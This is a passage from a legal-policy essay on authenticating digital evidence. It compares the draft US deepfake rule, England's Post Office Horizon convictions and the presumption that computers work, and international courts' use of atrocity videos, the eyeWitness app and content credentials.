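The phone video would probably have four or five of these features even if it was genuine. The list is meant to help judges recognise a serious challenge, and some entries, such as contradictory evidence, would do that well. The rest could let the officer shift the burden by describing how anonymous footage normally arrives. Police footage would rarely have these gaps, because the force keeps the originals and the logs. The list would be safer if the note said that missing data counts only when the proponent would be expected to have it.

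### Experts, money and control of the original

Who bears the burden depends on who offers the recording. When prosecutors offer a video, the defendant has to make the first showing, and he may not be able to afford it. Federal law lets a court pay for experts that a poor defendant needs, but his lawyer must first explain why one is necessary, which can be hard to do without an expert. In the phone video case, the poorer party is the one offering the recording. The officer's employer can hire an analyst to raise doubts, and the man suing, who has no right to a publicly funded expert in a civil case, may have to hire one to answer them.

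Access to the original device matters as much as money. Lars Daniel, a digital forensics examiner whose article Capra quotes, says that examining the device rather than the file has held up best in his experience. A phone holds the disputed photograph among thousands of others, with records of which app created it and when. A picture that has no trace in those records is probably not genuine. In a prosecution, the police or the government may hold the device.

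In *Martinez*, the defendant asked to inspect the original wiretap equipment, saying that this would help prove the recordings fraudulent. The judge refused, reasoning that the government would be able to authenticate them. Capra criticises the result because it left the jury with an unsupported claim. The claim sounds very general and may have been baseless, but the government held the material that could have made it specific. Draft Rule 901(c) does not give a challenger access to an original before he must make his showing. Without that access, the rule's first step will be hardest for people accused on the basis of recordings that the state controls.

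In *DeMissie v. Ford* (2026), a Nevada case in the agenda book, the parties holding the footage did respond to the challenge. A man suing over a scuffle with casino security claimed that someone had inserted words he never said into police and casino footage, and pointed to a 2.44-second jolt in the casino's video. The police systems administrator swore that the department could not add material to its recordings, and the casino supplied a forensic analyst's report. The judge also watched the footage and found no sign of alteration. The plaintiff had to prove his claim more likely than not on this motion, and he lost on this point because he did not rebut the declarations. The ruling looks sound on that record. But the sworn assurances came from the police and the casino, the two organisations he accused, and few people in his position could have paid for an independent check.

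### Other ways to divide the work

Delfino wants to go further than the committee and have judges, not juries, decide whether evidence is authentic. According to Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*, she proposed this because studies are beginning to show that jurors cannot detect deepfakes. She says the committee dismissed the idea "out of hand". Her plan would protect a party from a juror's mistaken hunch and from a lawyer who plays on it. But a single judge's mistake would be final, and judges seem to be no better at spotting fakes. The plan would also face a constitutional objection in criminal cases. In *Crane v. Kentucky* (1986), the Supreme Court held that a defendant could tell jurors how the police had obtained his confession even though a judge had already found it voluntary. A defendant would have a similar argument for telling jurors why he thinks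 a video is fake.

Capra quotes an essay by Edward Cheng, another law professor, who argues that no new rule is needed. Cheng expects that as fakes become common, jurors will trust recordings less and rely more on the witnesses who present them. That prediction may be right, but it is bad news for anyone who has a genuine recording and no witness, because jurors will be warier of anonymous clips too. The witnesses they are likely to trust will often be police officers.

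Louisiana's Act 250 of 2025 requires lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify evidence before offering it. A lawyer who offers an exhibit without disclosing that it is false or artificially manipulated, when she knew or should have known that it was, can face contempt proceedings or professional discipline. The act does not change the test for admitting evidence. It should discourage lawyers from passing on a client's obvious fake, although it does little about people who represent themselves. It could also make a cautious lawyer reluctant to offer an anonymous clip she cannot verify, and so keep a genuine recording from reaching the judge.

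Canada has relied mainly on guidance. Mach (2026), in *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*, reported on 20 October that the council, which oversees federally appointed judges, had updated its advice on AI tools and deepfakes. According to Lee's summary, the council advises judges neither to accept nor to dismiss claims of fakery automatically. This is close to the first step of draft Rule 901(c), but the advice sets no fixed threshold and does not shift the burden.

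Canadian judges apply this advice alongside a statute with a low threshold. Under the Canada Evidence Act, the party offering an electronic document must produce evidence capable of supporting a finding that it is what it purports to be. The Act also presumes a document's integrity when a party offers it against the opponent who recorded or stored it. That presumption would help the man in the phone video case if he obtained the police force's own footage, but not with his anonymous clip. Ontario may add firmer rules for civil cases. Wilbur (2026) wrote in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* that the province's draft would cover deepfakes and that its text was due in November.

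### The Boston meeting

In 2025, the American committee chose not to seek public comment on its draft and kept the text ready in case problems arose, according to UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)*. In May 2026 it postponed the question again, until its autumn meeting. In *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that speaks for companies and defence lawyers, described the task of that meeting's symposium as deciding whether the two AI rules were necessary and, if so, how to make them workable.

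Brinsa describes the panel on deepfakes that opened the committee's meeting in Boston on 15 October 2026. Shira Anderson, policy counsel at OpenAI, said she did not believe there would be a scientific method for detecting AI images in the future. She said that no single check works on all files because every company uses a different watermark. Devin Norder of Meta said that people cannot distinguish the output of recent models from authentic media. If they are right, the first showing under Rule 901(c) will usually come from the history of the file rather than the picture itself, and this will favour whoever has kept the records.

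Draft Rule 901(c) is still an unapproved working draft after the meeting, and Law360 reports that the wider AI project has stalled. Federal courts therefore still apply the low threshold of Rule 901(a) to deepfake challenges, even those supported by good evidence. If the committee had published the draft in May, the rule could have taken effect in December 2028 at the earliest.

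## The Post Office Horizon convictions

American courts usually expect a party who calls a recording fake to point to specific evidence. English courts expect much the same of anyone who disputes computer evidence, but the defendants in the Post Office cases could not get the evidence they needed. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), courts reportedly convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters, who run local post offices, of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015. The evidence against them came from Horizon, an accounting system that turned out to be faulty.

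The Post Office's own records prevailed over the true testimony of many people who said they had taken nothing, while the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held the material that would have supported them. No recording was disputed in these cases, but the man with the anonymous phone video could face the same difficulty if a police force's signed footage contradicted his clip.

### Section 69 and its repeal

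Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required a party offering computer evidence in an English criminal trial to prove that nobody had used the computer improperly and that it was operating properly at all material times, or that any faults had not affected its output. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, summarised the section in these terms in a House of Lords debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026).

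The requirement was easier to meet than it sounds. A person responsible for the computer could sign a certificate, much as an engineer can under American Rule 902(13). In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords, then the highest court, let a store detective testify that a shop's tills were working properly, ruling that a witness who knew how the system normally worked did not have to be a computer expert.

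The Law Commission, which advises Parliament on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997. It argued that section 69 missed the main causes of error, since most computer mistakes are either obvious or come from data entered incorrectly. It added that certifying every part of a complex, networked system was becoming impractical, and that a party who had received a printout from someone else's computer might be unable to prove anything about that computer. The Law Gazette reports that the Post Office lobbied for the change, and describes the worry that prosecutions might fail merely because the evidence did not meet technical requirements.

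Parliament repealed section 69 through the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999, with effect from 2000. That left an older common-law rule, under which courts presume that a machine was working unless there is evidence to the contrary. Judges had applied this presumption to traffic lights and speedometers. If the accused produces enough evidence to put the machine's reliability in issue, the prosecution must prove that it was working.

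The rule makes sense for a traffic light, because passers-by notice when the light fails. But the only sign of a bug in accounting software may be a wrong total. The Law Commission's view of computer errors also favoured the Post Office, since an error that was not obvious would look like a mistake by the person at the counter.

### Seema Misra's shortfall

The Post Office installed Horizon in its branches in 2000. The system recorded each transaction and calculated how much cash and stock a branch should hold. *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021), the Court of Appeal's judgment in the main appeal over the convictions, explains what happened when a branch held less. The sub-postmaster could not dispute the figure within Horizon. She could ring a helpline, but the Post Office treated the shortfall as her debt, and she could not begin a new trading period without declaring that her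 accounts were complete. Some people paid with their own or borrowed money. Others entered false figures to hide a loss they did not accept, and the Post Office could then charge them with a crime for doing so. It brought these prosecutions itself, so the same organisation claimed the money, relied on the records and decided whom to take to court.

Seema Misra ran the post office in West Byfleet, Surrey, from 2005 until the Post Office suspended her in 2008 over a shortfall of about £74,000. She admitted false accounting but denied theft, and went on trial in October 2010. Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer, testified for the prosecution. Her expert suggested ways Horizon might go wrong, but he could not show that any had happened at her branch. The jury convicted her, and the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison when she was eight weeks pregnant.

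Fujitsu held three kinds of record that could have helped Misra's expert. The audit data captured every keystroke at a branch. When a sub-postmaster's complaint reached Fujitsu's investigators, they opened a report called a PEAK, and the PEAKs fed into a Known Error Log. The Post Office had a contractual right to all three. Yet the Court of Appeal knew of no PEAK or Known Error Log that the Post Office had disclosed in any of the 42 prosecutions before it, including Misra's.

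In *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, a post on his website Post Office Scandal, the journalist Nick Wallis writes that he knows of no sub-postmaster's case in which anyone quoted the presumption, but argues that it still shifted the burden in practice. The prosecution could begin with Horizon's total as a fact, and the defendant had to find a reason to doubt it. Misra could offer only her word that she had not taken the money and an expert who lacked the records he needed.

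The prosecution also relied on the fact that thousands of branches used Horizon, which is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose, using invented figures, that 12,000 branches each close their accounts 12 times a year, and that bugs create a false shortfall in 1 closing out of 10,000. Horizon would be right 99.99 per cent of the time and still produce about 14 false shortfalls a year. Investigators looked at branches with shortfalls, so all 14 would fall under suspicion. If thefts caused another 14 shortfalls, half the suspects would be innocent.

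### Bates v Post Office

Alan Bates, a former sub-postmaster, led several hundred others in a civil claim. In December 2019 the High Court judge, Mr Justice Fraser, found that 25 bugs could have affected branch accounts and that 22 of them had lasting effects. His appendix, the High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019), lists the years in which branches experienced each bug. He called the original version of Horizon "not remotely robust". The online version that replaced it in 2010 was slightly better, but he found that the Post Office's confidence in its accuracy was not justified before February 2017.

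The judgment also shows how the Post Office and Fujitsu treated witnesses. Around 2000, several sub-postmasters reported that Horizon had recorded sales nobody had made. Royal Mail engineers saw these phantom transactions at one branch, but Fujitsu still blamed operator error. Nearly two decades later, a sub-postmaster named Latif testified that £2,000 had vanished from the system during a routine transfer between two terminals. The Post Office had trusted him to train other sub-postmasters but disputed his account in court, and Fraser believed him.

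Fujitsu could also insert, edit or delete a branch's data remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing. Fraser found that if Fujitsu inserted a transaction, "this would look as though the SPM [sub-postmaster] had done it". A prosecutor who relied on an entry under a sub-postmaster's name was assuming that no one at Fujitsu had made it, which the sub-postmaster could not check. The remote access came to light only during the litigation.

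The Post Office could have investigated disputed shortfalls with the audit data, which Fraser considered the best evidence of what had happened. Getting the data from Fujitsu took time and money, so staff used summary reports, which Fraser found confusing, contradictory and sometimes wrong.

Staff of both companies met to consider a 2010 note about a bug then affecting about 40 branches. The note set out three options. The first was for Fujitsu to alter the branches' figures, at the risk of raising questions of "tampering". The second might reveal to branches that Horizon could lose data. The third was to leave the accounts uncorrected and write off the loss. According to the note, the bug could also affect legal cases in which branches disputed Horizon's data. The bug affected the online version of Horizon, which arrived after Misra had lost her branch, so it cannot have caused her shortfall.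 It would still have been relevant to a jury deciding whether to trust the company's assurances about its software.

### Hamilton v Post Office and the 2024 Act

English prosecutors must give the defence any material that might reasonably undermine their case or assist the accused. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 convictions, including Misra's, because the Post Office had failed in its duties of investigation and disclosure. It held that these defendants could not have had a fair trial, and that prosecuting them at all was an affront to the conscience of the court. It upheld the other three convictions because those cases had not depended on Horizon's reliability.

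The judgment quotes an August 2010 report by Rod Ismay, a senior Post Office manager, written two months before Misra's trial. Ismay considered an independent review of Horizon and warned that "any investigation would need to be disclosed in court". He added that if people thought the Post Office doubted its own system, it would have to stop all its prosecutions. He also treated past prosecutions as support for the view that the sub-postmasters were guilty, so convictions that the Post Office had won without disclosing the error logs became a reason not to examine the system.

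In July 2013 a barrister advising the Post Office, Simon Clarke, wrote that Jenkins had known about bugs and not disclosed them in his evidence. The Post Office did not tell Misra, whose conviction stood for almost eight more years.

Appeals were too slow for the number of people affected, and many never applied. Parliament therefore passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024, which became law on 24 May. It quashed the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland that met its conditions, without individual hearings. Scotland passed its own Act. Ministers accepted that this might clear some people who had stolen money. By then it would have been very hard to separate the guilty from the innocent, because prosecutors had relied on Horizon instead of investigating where the money had gone.

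### The argument over reform

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for views on the presumption in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*. The government's main concern, according to National Technology News' *UK government to examine the presumption that computer evidence is always correct*, is that making prosecutors prove every device works could slow cases down. A fraud trial may involve thousands of digital documents. One way to limit the burden is to treat text messages and social media posts separately from evidence that software itself generates, an option DIGIT reports the government was considering.

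DIGIT also reports the government's view that the Horizon convictions came from deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, which changing the presumption would not prevent. There is a lot of truth in this, because section 69 would have let the Post Office rely on a certificate, and an organisation willing to withhold error logs might well have signed one. But the presumption that a computer was working also gives prosecutors less reason to check its logs. If the Post Office had needed to prove that Horizon worked, at least some defence lawyers and judges would have asked what evidence it had.

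Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence*, proposed moving the burden to the prosecution and applying three levels of scrutiny according to the type of system. In February 2026 Chakrabarti and others proposed reinstating section 69 through an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill. The government did not support it, so in March they proposed a narrower version, set out on Parallel Parliament. It would have removed the presumption and admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if the court thought that nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable.

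The March version answers most of the objection about routine evidence, because courts would admit unchallenged phone records and receipts as they do now. It does less for a defendant who has no means of challenging the evidence. Baroness Kidron, one of its supporters, asked how a person could dispute a computer's output without proper access to the system that produced it. The amendment left that to rules of court. It would also have done little for the many sub-postmasters who pleaded guilty, since their cases never reached the stage where a judge would test the evidence.

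Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer who had long campaigned for the sub-postmasters, cited a letter from the justice minister, Baroness Levitt, about other countries' rules on digital evidence. France requires digital evidence to be reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication. He observed that criminal courts in those countries had not stopped functioning. The comparison is useful but rough, because the letter's summary doesn't show how strictly judges there apply the rules.

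Levitt called the amendment "extremely important", according to Parallel Parliament. After meeting her, Arbuthnot believed she would act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases, rather than through legislation. He was willing to accept this, though he said it left in place the "absurdity" of presuming computers reliable. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment, and the bill became law on 8 May 2026. In September the ministry's page still listed its call for evidence simply as closed, more than a year after the deadline for replies.

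The Post Office is contesting appeals over an older accounting program called Capture, which branches ran from floppy disks before Horizon. Lord Beamish, a Labour peer, told the Lords there were probably fewer than 30 such cases. In the first to reach the Court of Appeal, the convicted woman has died and her elderly husband is waiting for the result. *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (Flinders, 2026) reports that an influential group told the Post Office there was a "clear case" that these convictions were unsafe.

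### Signature checks and closed logs

Neither *Bates* nor *Hamilton* concerned media files, so any lesson for provenance systems is an inference. Provenance systems have a technical advantage over Horizon, since either side's expert can repeat a signature check. Misra's expert could not recalculate her shortfall because Fujitsu held the data and the software that had produced the figure.

But repeating the check doesn't show whether the signer was entitled to use the key. Someone who obtained the key could sign a false record that appeared to come from the camera, just as an entry Fujitsu inserted appeared to come from the sub-postmaster. The camera's maker may hold the log of who had access to the key, the list of known faults and other customers' reports. If a court presumed that the signing system worked, the man with the phone video would need evidence from those closed records to challenge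 the police footage. Some laws already create a presumption for blockchain records.

The comparison overstates the danger in one respect. A Horizon shortfall was often the only evidence that a crime had happened, whereas a signed video is usually one exhibit among several, and jurors can watch it and compare it with witnesses' accounts. The man suing the officer also has his own recording, which the sub-postmasters did not. But he could have less access to records than they did. The Post Office had a contractual right to everything Fujitsu knew about Horizon, so a court could at least blame it for not asking. A police force that buys cameras from a foreign company may have no right to the company's signing logs, and could truthfully tell the court it had nothing to disclose.

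## Video of atrocities recorded without credentials

Unlike the sub-postmasters, who had little besides their word to dispute Horizon's records, victims of war crimes often have recordings. But many of these reach investigators through social media, with no signature, no log and no known maker. If courts came to expect Content Credentials, this footage would be among the first evidence they discounted. International judges have already had to decide how far to trust such footage.

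### The Al-Werfalli warrants

In *The Prosecutor v. Mahmoud Mustafa Busayf Al-Werfalli* (2017), judges of the International Criminal Court ordered the arrest of a commander in the Al-Saiqa Brigade, an elite Libyan unit fighting in Benghazi. They found reasonable grounds to believe that he had killed 33 captives, or ordered others to kill them, in seven incidents between June 2016 and July 2017. Videos of all seven had appeared on social media. In the first, he shoots a hooded man whose arms are in the air. In the last, he reads out a "decree" dated 17 July 2017, and he and his men shoot 20 hooded prisoners in groups. That video appeared six days later, and the prosecutor asked for a warrant nine days after that.

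The judges' account of the killings consists almost entirely of what the videos show, but they also listed witness interviews, the brigade's internal orders and reports by international and non-governmental organisations. Middle East Eye's *Libyan warlord faces ICC warrant* therefore overstates the role of the videos when it describes the warrant as based "solely" on evidence from social media.

### How investigators check footage from strangers

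Investigators usually begin with geolocation, which means working out where the video was filmed. They compare fixed features in the picture, such as a minaret, a road junction or the pattern of windows in a building, with satellite images and photographs of known locations. If the scene matches only one place, they can look for people who live there and for other cameras that were running.

They then try to establish the time, a step called chronolocation. The date of the first post gives the latest possible date for the events, and shadows can narrow the time of day. If a man 1.8 metres tall casts a shadow 1.8 metres long on flat ground, the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon. At Benghazi's latitude in mid-July, this happens about three and a quarter hours before the sun reaches its highest point and again the same time after it. The direction of the shadow shows whether it is morning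 or afternoon. The sun follows nearly the same path in late May, so shadows alone can't establish the date. Weather records may help, because a video of a soaked street is unlikely to come from a dry week.

Footage of the same event from a second, unconnected person is often the best check on a video, since a forger would have to make two videos agree from different angles. Witnesses can add what no camera recorded, such as who the victims were and who took them away.

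These checks are better at verifying a video's surroundings than the people in it. If a forger swaps one face in a genuine video, the buildings, shadows and weather will still be correct. The majority in New York's *Matter of M.S.* raised a similar concern about familiar rooms.

The gunman's identity was also the weak point in the court's *Second Warrant of Arrest* (2018), which concerned the shooting of ten blindfolded people outside a Benghazi mosque on 24 January 2018, the day after a bombing there. The prosecutor submitted a report from an independent institute that had found no trace of manipulation in the locations, weapons or people, and a witness confirmed the place. The judges held that the video had "sufficient indicia of authenticity" for that stage of the case. But they accepted that nobody could identify the gunman from his face, because he mostly has his back to the camera.

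They relied on other evidence for that. The video showed the killings, but the most telling evidence that Al-Werfalli committed them came from his own side. A spokesman for the Libyan National Army, the coalition whose offensive the brigade had joined, had announced that Al-Werfalli admitted the killings. The coalition's commander, Khalifa Haftar, had allegedly confirmed them in a letter to the prosecutor, and a United Nations report supported the allegation.

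All these findings were provisional, because at the warrant stage the judges heard only from the prosecutor and needed only "reasonable grounds to believe", a far lower standard than conviction requires. Al-Werfalli never reached The Hague. Unidentified gunmen reportedly shot him dead more than a year before the court closed the case (*ICC says Libya militia suspect dead, drops case*). The court's press release, *ICC terminates proceedings against Mahmoud Mustafa Busayf Al-Werfalli* (2022), shows that the judges used witness statements, photographs and social media material to establish his death. No defence lawyer had the chance to call the execution videos fake or ask for the originals, and no trial judge had to decide how much weight the videos deserved.

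Swedish courts did reach a verdict using similar material. According to the Leiden Guidelines' *National Courts*, a collection of case summaries on digital evidence, they convicted Raed Thaer Abdulkareem over conduct in the conflict in Syria and Iraq, relying mainly on photographs, a film and Facebook data. The district court ruled in December 2016, and his sentence later rose to nine months. The courts discussed no special rules for digital evidence in their judgments. Convincing deepfakes were rare then, so the case is a poor guide to how a court would treat a well-argued claim of fakery now.

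### The eyeWitness app

The International Bar Association launched a camera app called eyeWitness to Atrocities in 2015 to spare courts some of this reconstruction. The app's director, Wendy Betts, said in *eyeWitness app launches to verify atrocity crimes* that the main problem was verification, because so much footage reaches social media without the data needed to authenticate it.

The eyeWitness app records the time, date, location and device as the user films, and computes a hash of the file, so the custody record starts at filming rather than when a lawyer receives the file. It encrypts the footage and keeps it out of the phone's ordinary gallery. The user must upload the footage to the project's server before sharing it, which leaves a master copy that anyone can later compare with other versions, as Betts explains in *Mass atrocities?*, a JusticeInfo article on war crimes apps. Volunteer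 lawyers then catalogue the footage for courts and investigators.

People who film atrocities may have their phones searched, so the app's designers added some protection. Users can submit footage anonymously, change the app's icon to make it harder to spot, and quickly delete the app and its contents, according to the International Bar Association's *Technology meets justice* (2025). The app works with poor connections but only on Android phones.

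A court that accepts this record has to trust the Bar Association and LexisNexis, the company that hosts the server. Unlike the White House and the Post Office, neither is keeping evidence about its own conduct. But the project exists to help bring people to trial, so a defendant has good reason to ask how the system works. Just Security's *Incorporating Digital Technology in the Investigation of International Crimes*, an article by international lawyers who took part in the app's first case, notes that any party may request documents explaining the technology and that failing to supply them may jeopardise the evidence, a rule that would have greatly helped the sub-postmasters' lawyers.

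### The trial in Kalehe

In May 2012 a Rwandan rebel militia, the FDLR, attacked two villages in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. *New technology used in Congolese trial for first time*, another JusticeInfo article, reports that the attackers killed 14 people in Lumenje and about 30 in Kamananga nine days later. TRIAL International's *Kamananga and Lumenje* (2019) puts the total at 48. In August and September 2018 a military court sitting in Kalehe, near the villages, tried two commanders, Gilbert Ndayambaje and Evariste Nizeimana. It convicted both of crimes against humanity and war crimes and sentenced them to life in prison.

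No court had admitted images captured with eyeWitness before this case. One of the victims' lawyers had filmed evidence of mass graves during a fact-finding mission in July 2017, and the court watched an extract, according to WITNESS's *Use of Video Evidence leads to Justice in Democratic Republic of Congo*. WITNESS had trained the lawyers to film and preserve evidence.

People connected with the case disagree about how much the footage mattered. Debevoise & Plimpton's *Pro Bono Project Leads to Crimes Against Humanity Ruling in the DRC* (2018) called the footage central to the convictions, but the firm had worked on the app from the start. JusticeInfo's *Mass atrocities?* was more cautious. It was published before the full written judgment was available, so it was impossible to tell what the footage had contributed.

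The lawyer filmed more than five years after the attacks. The app's data could support the claim that the video came from a particular village on a particular day and that nobody had altered it since, but it could not show who had killed the people in the graves. Other evidence, presumably including survivors' accounts, must have connected the two commanders with the killings. Lawyers writing in Just Security accept that photographs and video alone "will never be enough" for a successful prosecution.

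The footage may still have influenced the judges in a less measurable way. Guy Mushiata of TRIAL International, an organisation that supported the victims, said the atmosphere in the room "switched dramatically" when the court watched it. A picture of a grave conveys the scale of a crime far better than a document, but it is just as moving when the defendant is innocent.

The execution videos from Benghazi had a much weaker technical record than the Congolese film, but they were better evidence of who was responsible because they showed the killings. Al-Werfalli speaks to the camera in one of them, so whoever filmed it was probably on his side and had no reason to use an app designed to secure convictions. A court that favored recordings with a complete technical history would often have to set aside footage that perpetrators made of themselves.

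### The Berkeley Protocol

Without a record from the time of filming, investigators have to build one from the time they find the file. The United Nations human rights office and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, published guidance on how to do this, known as the Berkeley Protocol. It is not binding law. Dashti (2026), in *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof*, lists five activities that it covers, and a video like those from Benghazi shows what each involves:

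1. **Identifying.** The investigator searches for relevant posts, looks for the earliest upload, and notes who runs the account that posted it.
2. **Collecting.** She saves the video together with its web address, the date and the surrounding post, and hashes the file. Speed matters, because platforms often remove violent footage.
3. **Preserving.** She stores the collected file untouched, works only on copies, and logs everyone who handles it.
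4. **Analysing.** She assesses the source, carries out the checks on place and time, and looks for signs of editing and for independent evidence.
5. **Presenting.** She explains to the court what she did and how sure she is, without exposing people who could be in danger.

The hash made during collection protects only against later tampering. Dashti, a lawyer at the University of Tehran, points out that an entirely synthetic video can have a coherent history of uploading and preservation. Analysis is therefore the only one of the five steps that can expose a video faked before it was first posted.

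### Dashti's three-stage test

No chamber of the International Criminal Court has yet ruled on a fully argued claim that an exhibit is synthetic. Dashti proposes a procedure for making such a ruling.

In the first stage, the proponent gives a basic account of what the item is, where it came from and how investigators preserved it. The detail the court expects depends on how important the item is and what the proponent could reasonably obtain. For example, it expects less for a background image than for the only recording of an order to kill. The proponent should also disclose any credential, watermark or platform label, and any known use of AI to enhance the file, but need not run every exhibit through a detector.

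In the second stage, the opponent must give a concrete reason to suspect this particular item, such as conflicting versions of the video, metadata that contradicts the proponent's account, a watermark associated with AI generation, or a properly documented detector alert about a specific face or stretch of sound. Saying that AI can fake videos is not enough, and neither is a screenshot of a detector score or a missing credential alone.

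If the opponent succeeds, the judges review the video as closely as the doubt warrants. They might order disclosure of the original file, allow focused questions or appoint an expert. They could also give the video less weight or, in exceptional cases, exclude it. Dashti wants judges to state whether the objection affects the video's weight or its admissibility, so that general unease about AI does not lower an exhibit's value without their saying so.

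The second stage raises a legal problem. Article 67(1)(i) of the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the court, protects an accused person from "any reversal of the burden of proof or any onus of rebuttal". If an accused had to prove that a video was fake, the test would clearly break this rule. Dashti gives four reasons why it does not:

- The second stage decides only whether the judges look more closely at one item. It does not decide guilt or any part of the charge.
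- The accused has to point to a reason for doubt and does not have to prove anything.
- An accused who gives no adequate reason can still attack the video's weight, and the prosecution must still prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.
- The prosecution faces the same requirement when it claims that defence evidence is synthetic.

Dashti also compares the test with Rule 79 of the court's procedure, under which the defence must give notice if it plans to rely on an alibi. The notice lets the prosecution prepare, but the prosecution still has to prove its case. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, as Dashti acknowledges, because Rule 79 concerns defences and the test concerns evidence. The two also differ in practice, because an accused person knows where he was but may know nothing about a video that a stranger made.

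The protection therefore depends heavily on the defence's access to evidence. Dashti argues that when the prosecution holds the original file, metadata or collection notes that could have made an objection specific, judges should consider disclosure before rejecting the objection as too vague. In *Martinez*, a federal judge refused the defendant's request to inspect the wiretap equipment. The defendant would have had a better chance under this approach. Dashti accepts that requiring the accused to produce an expert before judges will hear an objection would come close to what Article 67 forbids.

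Some grounds for objection under Dashti's test, such as a missing original, are also common in genuine footage. The list proposed for draft Rule 901(c) has the same weakness, but a successful objection under that rule would raise the standard that the proponent must meet. Under Dashti's test, it leads to a closer look, which might end with a witness confirming the location. A genuine video with gaps in its history would be much less likely to be excluded under Dashti's test, provided the court had the time and money for the review.

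### What a missing credential proves

Dashti would treat a missing credential as "ordinarily neutral", especially for old, reposted or conflict-zone footage. How much the absence matters would depend on whether the file should reasonably have had a credential, and on any evidence that someone removed it.

If no fake carries a credential and 5 per cent of genuine videos do, then 95 per cent of genuine videos and all fakes lack one. A missing credential therefore multiplies the odds that a video is authentic by 0.95. If instead 90 per cent of genuine videos carry a credential, the multiplier falls to 0.10.

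Suppose the other evidence puts the odds that a video is genuine at 4 to 1, an 80 per cent chance. The table shows how a missing credential changes that figure as credentials become more common.

| Genuine videos that carry a credential | Multiplier when one is missing | Chance that the video is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 80% |
| 5% | 0.95 | 79% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 67% |
| 90% | 0.10 | 29% |
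| 99% | 0.01 | 4% |

The Benghazi videos belong in the first row of the table. They were posted in 2016 and 2017, and C2PA published its first standard in 2022, so their lack of a C2PA credential is not evidence for or against their authenticity. At 5 per cent adoption, treating a missing credential as neutral is still almost exactly right. At 90 per cent, ignoring a missing credential would be a serious mistake if the video came from someone whose phone adds one automatically.

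Applying the 90 per cent figure to everyone would be just as serious a mistake. Suppose one group still signs only 5 per cent of its footage because its members have old phones or would be in danger if they signed. The right multiplier for their unsigned videos is 0.95. A judge who used the general rate would apply 0.10 and understate the odds that the videos are genuine by a factor of 9.5. In the example, a video with a 79 per cent chance of being genuine would appear to have a 29 per cent chance.

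Almost all the genuine videos affected by this mistake would come from that group. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 genuine videos carry a credential. Suppose also that 100 of the 1,000 come from the group, and only 5 of those have credentials. Then 95 of the 100 genuine videos without a credential come from the people least able to add one.

The relevant figure is also the share of genuine videos that still have a credential when they reach the court. If 90 per cent of phones signed their videos but apps stripped the credentials from half of those, 45 per cent would arrive with one, and the multiplier would be 0.55. The phone video of the police beating is therefore best compared with genuine clips that strangers forward through the same kind of account. The man suing doesn't know what phone the sender used, but his lawyer could test whether the app that delivered the clip preserves credentials.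 If it never does, the missing credential is not evidence that the clip is fake.

Assuming that no fake carries a credential makes a missing one look more suspicious than it is. If 20 per cent of fakes carried one, perhaps because forgers had got their files signed, the multiplier at 90 per cent would rise from 0.10 to 0.125. This correction is small, and far less important than an error about which group a video comes from.

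### Who would be left out

In December 2019, before the C2PA standard existed, WITNESS's *Ticks or it didn't happen* examined who would be unable to use apps that verify footage as it is recorded. The apps may not run on older phones or work with a poor internet or GPS signal. Somebody who suddenly sees police beating a man may not remember to open the app. Others use a disposable phone for safety, or can't risk having the app on a phone that soldiers might search. Signing can also expose the person who filmed, a danger WITNESS discusses in *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*.

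The report's most relevant example for the phone video is Amber Authenticate, the tool that hashes footage as it is filmed. In 2019 its maker worked mainly with American law enforcement, building it into officers' body cameras. An officer's account of a confrontation would therefore have technical support that a protester filming the same scene could not get, which could distort a trial even if neither of them lied.

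The companies that WITNESS interviewed saw their tools as an extra signal that people could choose to add, and did not want to make them a condition of being believed. WITNESS worried that regulators or the public might come to expect the signal anyway, and quoted the writer Zeynep Tufekci: "We need to make sure verification is a choice, not an obligation."

By March 2025, large platforms had begun adopting the C2PA standard, and WITNESS's concern had become more specific. In *Tomorrow's Great Digital Divide* (2025), WITNESS warned that courts could dismiss evidence of human rights violations because it lacked cryptographic metadata. It argued that much genuine material will never have traceable provenance, including everything recorded before these systems existed. It said people should not automatically discredit such content or automatically trust content that has a credential. WITNESS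 did not cite a case in which a court had excluded footage for lacking this metadata.

The usual reply is that credentials help the people who can use them, and that withholding them would not help anyone else. WITNESS largely agrees. In 2013 it released one of the first verification apps, which it built with the Guardian Project, a group of software developers. It later joined C2PA and led its work on threats and harms. During the war in Ukraine, Sam Gregory of WITNESS argued in The Hill's *To battle deepfakes, our technologies must track their transformations* that more people should have access to these tools, and that nobody should discredit an ordinary person in a besieged city for not using them while accepting a state broadcaster's well-documented footage.

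The arithmetic supports this reply while credentials are rare. Suppose that 5 per cent of genuine videos and 0.05 per cent of fakes carry one. Genuine videos are then 100 times as likely as fakes to have a valid credential, so finding one would raise the odds in the earlier example from 4:1 to 400:1. A missing credential would lower them by only about 5 per cent. The Congolese lawyers could therefore benefit from their app with almost no harm to the credibility of a villager who had filmed with an ordinary phone.

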